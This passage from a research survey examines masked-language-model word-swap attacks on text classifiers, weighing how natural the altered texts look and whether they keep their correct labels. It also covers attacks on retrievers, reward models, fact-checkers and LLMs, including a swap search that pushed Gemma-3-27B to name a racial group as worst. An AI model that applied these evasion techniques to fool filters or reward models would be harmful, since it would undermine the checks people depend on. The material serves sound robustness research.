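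Most of BERT-Attack's success on news therefore depended on words that are not close in meaning by this measure. The remaining 20.72% doesn't show how many tests were fair, because TextFooler already had the same rule and raters accepted only 24% of its replacements. The rule must also be rejecting some good replacements, such as words that mean the same only in a particular context.

When Hauser and colleagues compared each of TextFooler's altered texts with the original instead of the previous version, its success rate on AG News fell from 84.99% to 24.95%, with the thresholds unchanged.

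### Does the meaning have to survive?

A defender of these attacks can argue that a stress test only needs to preserve a text's correct label, not its meaning. If the label stays the same, a model that misclassifies the altered text has still made an error. By this standard, the ratings from Hauser and colleagues are too strict.

In named entity recognition, replacing context words usually leaves the correct labels unchanged, even when the sentence's meaning changes. "Maria Alvarez" is a person whether the committee thanks or blames her, but a changed context can occasionally make "Wilson" refer to a person instead of a company.

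Altered news stories often keep their correct topic label as well, because many words in a story point to the same topic. One BAE attack changed "Turner Newall", a company in a dispute over pensions, to "Turner network". The company's name is now wrong, but a story about unions and pensions still belongs under business. Hauser and colleagues did not ask their raters about topics, so their figures don't show how many of the altered news items kept the correct label.

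The reply is much weaker for sentiment, where a single word can decide the answer. Asthana, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *TCAB*, ran 12 attacks on classifiers for sentiment and for abusive comments, then asked online workers to rate a sample of the successful attacks. Five workers rated each text from 1 to 5, and the label counted as preserved if the middle rating fell on the correct side of 3. (For neutral tweets, it had to be exactly 3.)

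The table gives their results for BAE. The last column, the product of the other two, estimates how often BAE fooled a classifier without changing the correct label.

| Texts | Attack success rate | Label preserved | Estimated fair successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentences (sentiment) | 68% | 31% | 21% |
| IMDB reviews (sentiment) | 36% | 45% | 16% |
| Climate tweets (sentiment) | 52% | 48% | 25% |
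| Abusive tweets | 61% | 78% | 48% |
| Abusive Wikipedia comments | 61% | 79% | 48% |
| Abusive news comments | 71% | 74% | 53% |

Classifiers of film review sentences looked slightly easier to fool than classifiers of abusive Wikipedia comments before the correction, but were less than half as easy to fool after it. The percentages of texts that kept their labels are uncertain by about ten percentage points, because most are based on about 90 texts.

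Some of BAE's "successes" on film reviews are clearly its own errors, because the replacement word reversed the meaning. One reviewer was "dissatisfied with the movie as a whole", and BAE changed this to "satisfied". In another review, it changed "never manages" to "still manages". Both times, the classifier's prediction changed from negative to positive. An antonym filter should catch "satisfied" but probably not "still", since "never" and "still" are opposites only in certain sentences.

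Abusive comments usually contain more than one insult, which probably explains why their labels more often stay correct after a word is replaced. When BAE replaced "moron" in one comment with a meaningless word, the writer was still calling people fools with "no brains".

Garg and Ramakrishnan's annotators agreed with the original sentiment for about 85% of the texts in which BAE only replaced words, far more than in Asthana and colleagues' test. One likely reason is that Garg and Ramakrishnan filtered out antonyms, whereas Asthana and colleagues list sentence similarity as the only language check in the version they ran. Asthana and colleagues also scored more strictly, counting a middle rating of 3 as a lost label for positive and negative texts.

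Readers disagree with some labels even when the text is unaltered. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), readers agreed with the recorded sentiment for 88.78% of unaltered texts and 71.86% of altered ones. In *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (2023), two evaluators agreed with the original label more often for TextFooler's texts than for BAE's, the opposite of what Garg and Ramakrishnan mostly found.

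Replacing a word can also easily change the correct label in natural language inference, because the label depends on how two sentences relate. Suppose the premise is "A man is playing a guitar" and the hypothesis is "A man is playing an instrument". Replacing "a guitar" with "chess" gives a fluent premise that no longer supports the hypothesis.

Li and colleagues had three annotators label 100 original and 100 altered texts for each of two tasks, and took the majority answer. On MNLI, the annotators' accuracy fell from 90% on the originals to 70% on BERT-Attack's versions. On IMDB reviews, it fell from 91% to 85%, a difference that could be due to chance. Li and colleagues attribute the larger drop on MNLI to the many words that a premise and its hypothesis share, since changing a shared word in only one of the two sentences hides the connection between them.

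This may also help explain why so few of the examples generated for Adversarial GLUE passed the annotators' check. Four of the five tasks that Wang and colleagues chose depend on the relation between two texts, and the fifth is sentiment analysis.

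## How does naturalness trade off against difficulty?

Stricter filters would remove many of the bad replacements, but they would also leave the search with fewer ways to make the target model fail. Li, Zhang and colleagues wrote CLARE's choice of a replacement word as an optimisation problem that contains this conflict. For a text x with the correct label y, the program picks the word z that minimises

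p_f(y | x_z)

subject to p(z | x∖i) > k and Sim(x, x_z) > ℓ

Here p_f(y | x_z) is the probability the target model gives to y, the original text's correct label, once z fills the blank at position i. The lower this probability, the more difficult the text. The masked-model limit k is a proxy for naturalness, and the similarity limit ℓ is a proxy for shared meaning. The formula does not require y to be the correct label for the new text.

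Lowering k or ℓ can add candidates but never removes any, so the lowest p_f on the new list Z′ is at most the lowest p_f on the original list Z. If the minimum falls, the word that lowers it is one that the stricter limit excluded. Any gain in difficulty therefore comes from words that fit the context less well or change the sentence more, at least by these two measures.

Suppose an antonym filter has already removed "excellent" from the candidates to replace "poor" in "The service was poor". With k = 0.015, "terrible" and "slow" remain. The more damaging one, "slow", leaves the probability of "negative" at 0.81, so the classifier is still right. Lowering k to 0.005 adds "free", which reduces the probability to 0.42 and flips the prediction. The attack therefore succeeds only with the least probable word on the list, and that word also makes the correct label doubtful.

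This guarantee holds for a single replacement or for a search that tries every combination. A greedy search can occasionally do worse with a longer list, because a more damaging first edit may limit how much damage the second edit can add.

The formula doesn't indicate where to set the limits. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) points out that the search misses many good candidates if the similarity limit is too strict and accepts poor ones if it is too loose. RockNER controls difficulty more directly by skipping BERT's most probable words and drawing from lower ranks.

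### What each limit contributes

Li, Zhang and colleagues measured the trade-off by removing CLARE's limits one at a time and attacking the same 1,000 AG News items. They computed perplexity with GPT-2, a left-to-right language model, and the original items averaged 62.8. They used LanguageTool to count the grammar errors each attack added.

| Version of CLARE | Attack success rate | Perplexity | Added grammar errors | Sentence similarity |
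|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both limits | 79.1% | 86.0 | 0.17 | 0.76 |
| No similarity limit | 82.4% | 86.8 | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| No masked-model limit | 95.7% | 162.8 | 0.71 | 0.61 |

Removing the masked-model limit let CLARE fool the classifier on nearly every item, but perplexity almost doubled and added grammar errors quadrupled. Removing the similarity limit raised the success rate by only 3.3 points, part of which could be chance, and hardly affected fluency.

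The masked-model limit also did more than the similarity limit to keep the texts similar. Without the masked-model limit, average similarity fell to 0.61, even though every candidate still had to pass the similarity check. That check covers one edit at a time within a 15-word window, while the reported average measures the similarity of whole texts after all the edits. CLARE changed about three words per item, so small losses could add up.

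The 95.7% needs careful interpretation because this version of CLARE drew only 200 random tokens for each position and kept those that passed the similarity check. Searching the whole vocabulary would have taken too long. The test therefore compares words that suit the context with random words that mostly don't, and the random words were better at fooling the classifier.

The averages for perplexity, grammar and similarity cover only successful attacks, so each row covers a slightly different set of news items. The additional successes came from items on which the full CLARE method had failed, and these may have needed cruder edits, but they can't account for the whole rise in perplexity. If the 791 items on which full CLARE had succeeded still averaged 86.0, the other 166 would need to average about 530 to bring the overall average to 162.8.

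### Better candidates at the same fluency

A better source of candidates can improve the trade-off. Li, Zhang and colleagues showed why the source matters by adding a fluency filter to TextFooler, which takes its candidates from word vectors. The filter kept only the fifth of candidates that GPT-2 scored as most fluent. On Yelp reviews, perplexity fell from 163.3 to 90.0, but the success rate also fell, from 77.0% to 34.0%.

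BERT-Attack reached a 71.8% success rate on the same reviews, with a perplexity of 90.8 and almost the same sentence similarity as the filtered TextFooler. Taking candidates from a masked language model doubled the success rate with the same measured fluency. Some of these successes may be unfair, because perplexity and sentence similarity don't show whether the correct label changed, and Hauser and colleagues found that BERT-Attack's replacements kept the meaning less often than TextFooler's.

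Li, Zhang and colleagues also plotted each method's success rate against similarity and against perplexity at a range of thresholds. CLARE lost the least similarity as its success rate rose, and the perplexity curves showed much the same pattern.

The trade-off can also look very small, as it did when Li, Ma and colleagues lengthened BERT-Attack's candidate list. When they also tried cutting off improbable candidates on IMDB reviews, the target model's accuracy after the attack rose only from 11.4% to 12.4%, and the average number of queries fell from 454 to 440.

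This cut-off weakened the attack far less than CLARE's masked-model limit did, probably because BERT-Attack's candidates were already among BERT's top predictions. The cut-off removed the least likely of these, while the CLARE experiment replaced the candidate list with random words.

### The price of strict limits

When Morris and colleagues tightened TextFooler's limits, the attack's success rate fell by more than half, but the altered texts improved. On the three sets of reviews, average agreement that the meaning was preserved rose from 3.05–3.41 to 3.94–4.18 on the five-point scale. Judges asked to tell real short film reviews from altered ones were right 69.2% of the time with the original TextFooler and 58.8% with the strict version. Guessing would give 50%, so even the strict version's changes were sometimes detectable.

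In one surviving example, changing "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" to "Skip the films" changed the classifier's prediction from negative to positive. This is a real error because the advice to the reader is the same.

Morris and colleagues then removed the strict version's checks one at a time. The table gives the attack success rate.

| Check removed | Yelp | IMDB | Short film reviews | MNLI | SNLI |
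|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 13.9% | 10.6% | 14.3% | 7.2% |
| Grammar | 5.8% | 15.0% | 11.6% | 15.4% | 9.0% |
| Sentence similarity | 22.9% | 45.0% | 28.7% | 44.4% | 31.2% |
| Word similarity | 74.6% | 87.1% | 52.9% | 82.7% | 69.8% |

In this experiment, the word-similarity limit, which was meant to preserve meaning, weakened the attack by between 42 and 73 points, while the grammar check weakened it by less than two points on every dataset. The grammar check might have had a larger effect if LanguageTool had caught more of the errors.

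These figures are for synonyms from word vectors, so they don't apply directly to masked language models. But Hauser and colleagues also found that BERT-Attack and BAE lost most of their success on news when the replacements had to be close to the original words.

### Ratings from a few readers

The papers that introduced the masked-model attacks all included human ratings, and all were fairly positive. Most of them relied on very few people.

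To evaluate BAE, Garg and Ramakrishnan had three annotators rate how likely each text was to be an original, from 1 (surely altered) to 5 (surely original). The annotators first read 50 unaltered texts to learn what the data looked like. On two of the datasets, originals averaged 4.26 and 4.35, BAE's replacement-only texts averaged 3.91 and 3.89, and TextFooler's texts averaged 3.17 and 3.41.

The version of BAE that also inserted a word beside each replacement was rated less natural, at 3.71 and 3.76. It also lowered the BERT classifier's accuracy by at least 19 points more than replacement alone did on every set of reviews. Human ratings therefore show the same trade-off as automatic scores, though the differences in naturalness are small given that there were only three annotators.

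Three annotators also rated the grammar of BERT-Attack's texts from 1 to 5. On MNLI, the average fell from 4.0 for the original sentences to 3.6 for the altered ones, and on IMDB reviews it fell from 3.9 to 3.7.

Five online workers compared each of 300 news items altered by CLARE with TextFooler's version of the same item. They preferred CLARE's fluency and grammar in 42.5% of responses and TextFooler's in 8.9%, and had no preference in the rest. They also judged CLARE's version closer in meaning to the original in 56.1% of responses, and TextFooler's in 15.8%.

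TextFooler is an easy baseline to beat, since a text can read better than its "This flick citations disparate revel" and still look odd. Workers judging meaning were told to ignore differences in names and numbers. When CLARE changed "LOS ANGELES" to "Milwaukee NEXT" in a baseball report, a worker following those instructions would have had to ignore most of that change.

### A survey of 378 readers

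*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* reports a much larger test, with nine TextAttack attacks run at default settings against sentiment classifiers built on DistilBERT. The texts came from IMDB, Yelp and a set of short film reviews, and the test included only altered texts that had fooled the classifier.

Each of the 378 participants first read five altered and five unaltered texts, one at a time and in random order. For each one, they chose a sentiment label, rated how clear the meaning was, and decided whether a person had written the text or a computer had altered it. Later they compared other altered texts with the originals and rated how well they preserved the meaning.

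The table shows five of the nine attacks. The genetic algorithm is a faster version of the one by Alzantot and colleagues.

| Text | Suspected of alteration | Given the original label | Clarity (1–4) | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 50.6% | 55.4% | 2.64 | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.9% | 55.4% | 2.88 | 1.70 |
| BERT-Attack | 63.9% | 71.1% | 2.40 | 2.07 |
| TextFooler | 61.5% | 85.9% | 2.72 | 2.47 |
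| Genetic algorithm | 46.5% | 84.2% | 3.06 | 2.67 |
| Unaltered | 21.4% | 88.8% | 3.44 | – |

Readers suspected the texts from every attack far more often than the unaltered ones. BAE's texts looked more natural than TextFooler's, as Garg and Ramakrishnan had found. CLARE's advantage over TextFooler is small and could be chance, because each figure is based on fewer than 200 responses.

The ranking reverses when the attacks are judged by how often their texts keep the original label. Readers gave that label to 85.9% of TextFooler's texts but to only 55.4% of BAE's and CLARE's, little better than chance. These tasks have just two labels, so a reader who rejects the original label agrees with the classifier that the attack supposedly fooled. Readers did so for almost 45% of the texts from BAE and CLARE, a far higher share than Garg and Ramakrishnan's small panel had found for BAE.

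The search method may explain why masked-model substitutions can reverse a text's meaning. Antonyms often fit the context well enough to satisfy the masked-model constraint, and the search picks whichever word most weakens the classifier's support for the original label. TextFooler's replacements are more likely to sound unnatural but leave the correct label unchanged.

#### What made readers suspicious

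Readers were much more likely to suspect an altered text when its meaning was unclear. They suspected 86.8% of the altered texts with the lowest clarity rating and 25.5% of those with the highest. They could also suspect a text without identifying the changed words. They suspected BERT-Attack texts more often than those from most other attacks, but in the ones they suspected, they identified only 30.3% of the changed words, the lowest share for any attack.

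Changing more words made a text look more suspicious and less clear, but had no measurable effect on whether readers gave it the original label. Reversing one adjective can be enough to change the label, even though replacing ten words with harmless synonyms may not. Limiting the number of edits should therefore help naturalness more than validity.

Dyrmishi and colleagues report that readers in their survey noticed more grammar errors in the altered texts they took for human writing than in those they suspected. This result is odd, but the questionnaire asked whether a text respected the rules of grammar, and the figures make more sense if the analysis counted "yes" answers as errors. In the published figures, CLARE's texts contained errors most often when readers saw them alone (53.8%), but added errors least often when readers compared them with the originals (16.4%). BERT-Attack had the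 lowest share on the first question (23.7%) and the highest on the second (55.4%). If the answers to the first question were reversed, bad grammar did make readers suspicious, as one would expect.

#### How far the survey applies

All the texts were in English, expressed an opinion and had at most 50 words. Validity is especially hard to preserve in sentiment tasks because one word can decide the label. CLARE did much better on news topics, where workers chose the recorded label for 68% of its altered items and 71% of the originals. A reader might also miss a strange word more easily in a long review than in a single sentence.

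The survey also included many heavily altered texts, because Dyrmishi and colleagues wanted to cover all levels of change up to 40% of the words rather than sample texts in proportion to how often each attack produced them. Of the 194 responses to BERT-Attack's texts in the first part, 76 were for texts with 35–40% of their words changed. In its own paper, BERT-Attack changed 4.4% of the words in IMDB reviews. Since suspicion rises with the number of changes, typical texts from these attacks probably look less suspicious than those in the survey. The genetic algorithm had an advantage in the survey because its settings limit it to changing 20% of the words.

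### Why one score is not enough

TextFooler's texts were mostly valid but looked altered, while BAE's looked more natural but their correct labels had often changed. A single success rate does not show these differences. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that for six of the nine attacks, no other attack was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Choosing the best of those six requires deciding how much each criterion matters.

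Testers therefore need to measure difficulty, naturalness and validity separately, and preferably also count the texts that pass on all three. The survey doesn't report this count, but treating suspicion and labelling as independent gives a rough estimate. By that estimate, 27% of BAE's successful texts would both look human and keep their label, compared with 33% of TextFooler's and 70% of unaltered texts. The true figures may differ, since a confusing text is probably both harder to label and more suspicious.

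How natural a text must be depends on the purpose of the test. Morris and colleagues note that the same sentence can pass unnoticed in a young child's homework but look suspicious in an academic paper. Fake news has to convince its readers, so it can't be clumsily worded. People who download a pirated document may not mind that someone altered it to get past a filter. All these cases need a correct label, because without one nobody can tell whether the model made an error.

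Wang and colleagues discarded about 90% of the examples generated for Adversarial GLUE because few met all of the benchmark's requirements. They removed 60–80% before annotation because the examples either failed to fool other models or changed too many words. Of the remainder, they discarded 30–40% because annotators disagreed with one another, and another 20–30% because the correct label had changed.

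### Putting quality into the search

Some recent methods include text quality in the search objective. *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reverses CLARE's approach by requiring the target model to make an error and then maximising the quality of the text within a fixed number of queries. It first replaces random words with synonyms until the prediction changes. It then keeps trying other synonyms in those positions, guided by a weighted sum of scores for sentence similarity, number of words changed, grammar and perplexity.

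This order suits a tester who can see the model's predicted label but not its confidence. But a weighted sum lets a good score on one measure offset a bad score on another, and none of the four measures checks the correct label. Guo and colleagues report that a large language model judged their texts better at preserving meaning and easier to understand than those of rival methods.

Naturalness and difficulty also conflict in machine translation, although there is no fixed label to preserve. Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty*, used gradients to find word changes that make English texts harder to translate. Optimising for difficulty alone produced nonsense, so they added a penalty for ungrammatical text and, in one version, ran a second search to lower perplexity.

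That version turned "The Iraq Study Group presented its report at 12.00 GMT today" into "That odd old man insulted Marta at the market today". The new sentence is unrelated to the old one, but it is still a fair test because a translator can simply translate it. The average automatic score for translation quality fell from 0.93 to 0.82, compared with 0.88 for ordinary paraphrases.

The final perturbed texts had slightly lower perplexity than the originals, yet people found them somewhat less natural than paraphrases. Perplexity is evidently a less reliable sign of naturalness when a search has selected texts for low perplexity. The same problem may affect the fluency scores of any attack that filters its candidates with a language model.

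### More edits, or more subtle ones?

Several mild changes may be better than one drastic change, because extra edits in the survey did not make readers more likely to reject the label. Manjinder Singh, Alexander Brownlee and Mohamed Elawady tested a method of this kind in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*. Their genetic algorithm, GAversary, combines and revises sets of word changes, using counter-fitted vectors and the surrounding context to choose the words. The table compares GAversary's attacks on BERT classifiers with BAE's.

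| Test set | Accuracy before attack | Method | Accuracy after attack | Words changed | Sentence similarity | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 84.2% | BAE | 36.5% | 13.7% | 0.85 | 63 |
| | | GAversary | 19.5% | 20.7% | 0.84 | 133 |
| AG News | 95.1% | BAE | 81.6% | 7.3% | 0.93 | 123 |
| | | GAversary | 73.2% | 12.3% | 0.88 | 218 |

GAversary lowered accuracy more than BAE did, but it also changed over 50% more words. On the film reviews, accuracy fell by about 3.5 points for each percentage point of words changed with BAE and 3.1 points with GAversary. On AG News, the figures were 1.9 and 1.8. By this crude measure, GAversary's greater difficulty came from making more edits, since each edit did no more damage than BAE's.

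Singh and colleagues argue that GAversary's changes were typically more subtle than BAE's. In a review that called a film "powerful", BAE replaced the word with "short", while GAversary used "emphatic", which is closer in meaning. In a news item, GAversary sensibly changed "final frontier" to "ultimate frontier". But it also changed the "figures" in a real-life story to "numerals", and Singh and colleagues acknowledge that its replacements in the film review were less grammatical than BAE's.

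The GAversary paper includes no human ratings, so its evidence for subtlety is a handful of examples. If the survey's pattern holds, readers would find GAversary's texts more suspicious than BAE's because GAversary makes more edits, but they might give its texts the original label more often because its replacements are closer in meaning to the original words. Testing this would require readers to judge both methods' texts with the same share of words changed.

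## Does the method also expose large language models, search systems and fact-checkers?

Word swaps from a masked language model cause frequent errors in all of these systems. Few of the tests checked whether the altered text still had the same correct answer, so it is less certain how much the errors reveal about the systems.

With a classifier, an error is a wrong label, and the search tries to lower the probability of the correct one. Other targets need other definitions:

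| Target | What counts as an error | What guides the choice of words |
|---|---|---|
| Search system | An irrelevant passage ranks first | The passage's relevance score |
| Reward model, which scores a language model's responses | A worse response outscores a better one | The worse response's score |
| Fact-checker | The verdict on a claim changes | A proxy model's verdict |
| Image-and-text model | The right picture is no longer the best match for a caption | The similarity of caption and picture in a proxy model |
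| Large language model | The answer no longer matches the reference answer | Token probabilities, if the model returns them |

Models that return only text are the hardest to test, because a tester can see whether the final answer is wrong but not whether a swap has brought the model closer to an error. With token probabilities, a program can search for swaps that make a chosen answer more likely. Tamber and colleagues did this with Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google. They asked it which of three racial groups was the worst, and it named one after 45 swaps in the text that followed the question. They didn't try this on GPT 5.1, partly because the search needs token probabilities.

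### Search systems and reward models

Many search systems work in two stages. A retriever turns the query and every passage into vectors and finds the passages closest to the query. A reranker then rescores each of the top passages by processing it together with the query.

In February 2026, Tamber and colleagues reported attacks on a retriever built on BERT, a reranker built on Qwen3-0.6B and a reward model built on Llama-3.2-3B. For each search query, they took three passages that people had rated irrelevant and edited them until they ranked first. These passages competed against 8.8 million others in the retriever test and against the retriever's top 100 in the reranker test. For the reward model, they used 100 prompts, each with one good response and three rejected ones, and edited the rejected responses until they outscored the good one.

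They compared swaps proposed by ModernBERT-large with HotFlip and with cruder edits that added, removed or shuffled characters and words. HotFlip is a white-box method that uses the target's gradients to estimate which new token would raise the score most. The table gives success rates for models with no special training against attacks, with the average number of steps in brackets. A failed attack counts as 512 steps, the maximum.

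| Target | Masked-model swaps | Gradient-guided swaps | Crude edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | 100% (34) | 100% (16) | 99.7% (63) |
| Reranker | 93.8% (88) | 97.9% (62) | 94.2% (122) |
| Reward model | 99.3% (49) | 95.3% (94) | 93.3% (98) |

On the reward model, the masked-model swaps needed about half as many steps as the gradient-guided ones, without access to the reward model's internals. Reward models may penalise garbled text, which would favour a method that keeps text fluent, but the study didn't test this.

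The high success rates depend on a very large search. Each step can score 256 versions of a text, so 34 steps can take about 8,700 queries. When Tamber and colleagues used a smaller search for the crude edits, their success rate against the retriever fell from 99.7% to 72.2%. The number of steps is therefore a better way to compare targets than the success rate.

Larger models were not reliably harder to fool. In the Skywork-Reward-V2 family of strong reward models, masked-model swaps succeeded on 95.0% of responses for the 1-billion-parameter model, 89.7% for the 3-billion-parameter model and 93.7% for the 8-billion-parameter model.

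Tamber and colleagues also found the masked-model texts much more readable than the gradient-guided ones. They judged this from examples rather than reader ratings, but the examples support it. For a query about whether caffeine is a narcotic, they started with a passage about trees and altered its second half. The gradient-guided version includes "members lifestyle heavily for suspected brasil prison". The masked-model version includes "Many roots expand for tons of centimeters", which is at least grammatical.

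The search didn't limit changes in meaning, so its output could be readable but absurd. After 113 swaps, the passage about trees ended with rats craving coffee. It still didn't answer the query, so ranking it first was an error. But the search succeeded by steering the passage towards the query's topic, which is closer to writing spam than to testing whether harmless changes in wording matter.

The reward model example is more doubtful. The rejected response explained how to build a generator of racial slurs, and the good response refused to help. After 195 swaps, the rejected response ended with a garbled warning that generating racist content is illegal. The warning is arguably an improvement, although the refusal should still have scored higher.

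### Fact-checkers and misinformation classifiers

An automatic fact-checker takes a claim, retrieves relevant sentences, and decides whether they support the claim, refute it or do neither. In *Fact-Saboteurs*, Abdelnabi and Fritz (2022) attacked the evidence rather than the claim. They imagined someone tampering with Wikipedia to hide an inconvenient fact.

One attack on fact-checkers used BERT-Attack to replace words in up to five evidence sentences per claim. It chose which words to replace by their effect on a proxy model, a BERT classifier trained on pairs of claims and evidence sentences. When a different fact-checker was given the altered evidence, its accuracy fell from 89.0% to 50.7% on claims that Wikipedia supports, and from 71.2% to 59.7% on claims that it refutes. An attack using word vectors did less damage, leaving accuracy at 68.9% on supported claims and 65.4% on refuted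 ones.

The swaps worked partly by hiding the evidence from the retriever, which found only 30.3% of the altered sentences. Of the verdicts that changed, 69.3% became "not enough information". That may well have been correct, because Abdelnabi and Fritz did not require the altered sentences to keep the relevant facts. Their result shows that tampering with sources can disable a fact-checker, but not that the fact-checker misjudged the evidence it received.

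Another attack used a paraphrasing model to rewrite the evidence instead of changing individual words, then picked the version that the retriever ranked lowest for the claim. These paraphrases tended to leave out the relevant details without adding anything false. Accuracy fell to 51.0% on supported claims, about as low as under BERT-Attack, and to 54.3% on refuted claims, lower than under BERT-Attack.

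Fazla and colleagues directly attacked the text being judged. Their 2025 version of BeamAttack runs a beam search over replacement words suggested by RoBERTa, and at each step it can also keep a word unchanged or delete it. Keeping words avoids unnecessary edits, while deletion gives the search another option when no replacement works.

They tested BeamAttack on five tasks: recognising biased news, propaganda, false claims, rumours and misinformation about COVID-19. Overall, 97.16% of the attacks succeeded. Against BERT classifiers, the success rate was 80% on rumours and at least 98% on the other four tasks. Against RoBERTa classifiers trained to resist attacks, it was 87% on rumours and at least 97% on the rest. By comparison, BERT-Attack's rates ranged from 44% to 96% against BERT and from 32% to 79% against RoBERTa. BeamAttack's thoroughness made it slow, with an average of 144 seconds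 per news article against RoBERTa.

Human judges, however, found that only 7% of a sample of BeamAttack's texts kept the original meaning, while 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. One altered claim said that the band Rage Against the Machine had "stopped being pants" instead of "stopped being together". Fazla and colleagues attribute many of the changes in meaning to RoBERTa's suggestions, and suspect that deleting words caused much of the nonsense.

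All the judged texts came from the fact-checking task, and 96% of them targeted the toughened RoBERTa, for which BeamAttack used one of its widest searches, so the sample may be worse than BeamAttack's average output. But meaning matters especially in fact-checking, because a different claim usually needs a new verdict. The successful attacks on this target averaged 0.84 out of 1 on BLEURT, an automatic measure of shared meaning, which shows that even a high score guarantees little about whether an attack preserves meaning.

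### Large language models

*Semantic-Preserving Prompt Hijacking* describes an attack on models that return only text. It chooses words using the altered text's similarity to the original instead of the target model's confidence. The program replaces verbs and plural nouns with BERT's suggestions and, at the end of each clause, compares the altered text so far with the original. If the similarity stays well below a target of 0.8, the program moves 50 places up BERT's ranked list, towards more probable words; if it stays well above, the program moves 50 places down.

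The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-4o and seven open models this way. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after the changes for four of the nine models.

| Model | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Reading comprehension (SQuAD) | General reasoning (StrategyQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47.5 → 15.0 | 54.5 → 43.5 | 55.3 → 43.5 |
| GPT-4 | 27.5 → 2.5 | 51.8 → 32.4 | 57.3 → 43.7 |
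| Llama 3.1 70B | 47.5 → 5.0 | 47.8 → 27.3 | 47.3 → 35.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.0 → 10.0 | 44.2 → 37.8 | 64.0 → 59.7 |

There are several reasons to distrust the large falls in mathematics scores. The prompts required a number without any intermediate steps, which explains why GPT-4 got only 27.5% of the original questions right. A model that has to guess may lose a correct answer after any rewording. The scoring also counted a correct number in the wrong format as an error.

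The sample may have been very small as well. The paper reports using 1,000 questions per dataset, but every GSM8K score in its main results is a multiple of 2.5%, as expected with 40 questions. With that sample size, the 90.9% attack success rate against GPT-4 would mean that the model got 11 questions right before the attack and 10 of those wrong after it.

Changing a verb can also make the reference answer wrong, because verbs often determine how to solve an arithmetic problem. Replacing "buys" with "sells", for example, changes the right answer. No human checked whether the reference answers were still correct. In the one published example, a hotel worker who "runs" a bubble bath for each guest now "prepares" one, which doesn't change the answer. But the program could draw on BERT's top 13,000 predictions, over a third of its vocabulary, so many of its other choices probably fit less well.

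A milder test gave a more favourable result. *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (2025) tested two Google models on law exam questions after nlpaug, a software library, had replaced some words with BERT's suggestions. The paper reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash still did relatively well, especially on multiple-choice questions, and that both it and the older Gemini 1.5 Flash held up on open questions in English. One would expect nlpaug to do less damage, because it doesn't search for the words that hurt a model most.

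Stronger models have since replaced all the models used in these two tests. The tests also can't show whether a model that reasons step by step would make the same mistakes.

### The case for going back to synonyms

An old objection to masked language models is that they can suggest words that fit the context but change the meaning, and it has come up again in work on models that connect images with text. *HQA-VLAttack* gives the example "I ___ you", where "love" and "hate" fit equally well. It therefore uses counter-fitted word vectors where it can, and BERT-Attack only for words that have no such vector.

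The attack changes one word per caption, because captions are short. It tries every substitute for every word and keeps the one that makes the caption least similar to its picture, according to a proxy model. It then makes small changes to the picture and tests the altered caption and picture on other models.

BERT-Attack alone, which changed one word and left the picture untouched, was more effective in these experiments than changing only the pixels. With ALBEF as the proxy model, it succeeded 43.2% of the time when a version of CLIP, a widely used image-and-text model, had to find the right picture for a caption. Changing only the pixels succeeded 13.2% of the time. However, if BERT turns "dog" into "cat" in a caption, the original picture no longer matches, and a model that rejects it is correct.

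Word vectors reduce this risk but don't remove it. *HQA-VLAttack* accepts any substitute with a cosine similarity above 0.4. TextFooler's limit was stricter, at 0.7, and people still rejected most of its replacements. The full *HQA-VLAttack* method had much higher success rates than its rivals, reaching 62.1% in the same test, but this figure includes the effect of changing the picture. The researchers report that removing the word vectors weakened the attack. They didn't ask people whether the altered captions still matched the pictures.

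Synonyms can also be effective against large language models. *Semantic-Preserving Prompt Hijacking* compares TextFooler, which substitutes synonyms, with BERT-Attack, which gets its substitutes from a masked language model. On GPT-3.5-turbo, TextFooler did better on reading comprehension (78.6% against 65.3%) and simple arithmetic problems (50.4% against 12.0%), while BERT-Attack was slightly ahead on a third set, of mathematics questions (38.0% against 35.3%). The two methods also use different filters, so the source of the words may not explain the whole gap.

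### Large language models as a source of replacements

Unlike a masked language model, a large language model can be told to keep the meaning of a text. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024) compares the two approaches on four of the tasks that Fazla and colleagues used.

Their method, TREPAT, first asks a language model to rephrase each part of a text, usually in a more formal or informal style. It then splits each rephrasing into separate changes. For example, one model rewrote "The recent rise of food prices is resulting in widespread discontent" as "The recent surge in food prices has caused widespread unease". This gives three changes: "surge in" for "rise of", "has caused" for "is resulting in", and "unease" for "discontent". A beam search then looks for a combination that fools the classifier.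 A simpler version of TREPAT submits the rephrasings without splitting them.

Przybyła and colleagues allowed only 50 queries per text, because a social media site would probably block anyone who submitted thousands of versions of a post. They rephrased the texts with OLMo, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The table gives success rates against BERT classifiers.

| Texts (average length) | BERT-Attack | BeamAttack | TREPAT, separate changes | TREPAT, whole rephrasings |
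|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda (24 words) | 34.6% | 24.0% | 38.7% | 56.3% |
| Claims with evidence (41 words) | 30.9% | 10.1% | 44.4% | 64.4% |
| Twitter threads (320 words) | 5.3% | 3.6% | 14.2% | 17.1% |
| News articles (709 words) | 0% | 0% | 18.5% | 30.0% |

BERT-Attack failed on every news article because ranking the words used up all 50 queries. When Przybyła and colleagues changed it to choose words at random, it succeeded on 11.0% of the articles. Part of TREPAT's lead on long texts therefore comes from skipping the ranking rather than from better wording. With 250 queries per text, BeamAttack overtook TREPAT.

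Two linguists then compared 350 pairs of successful attacks without knowing which method had produced each text. One text in each pair came from TREPAT and the other from the best rival method, which was nearly always a version of BERT-Attack. When they had a preference, they chose TREPAT's text as closer in meaning to the original 64–75% of the time, depending on the task.

The results for naturalness were much closer. The linguists preferred TREPAT's text in 59% of cases for news articles, just over half for propaganda and Twitter threads, and only 40% for claims with evidence. They agreed on naturalness in just 63% of the pairs that both judged, so the small differences mean little.

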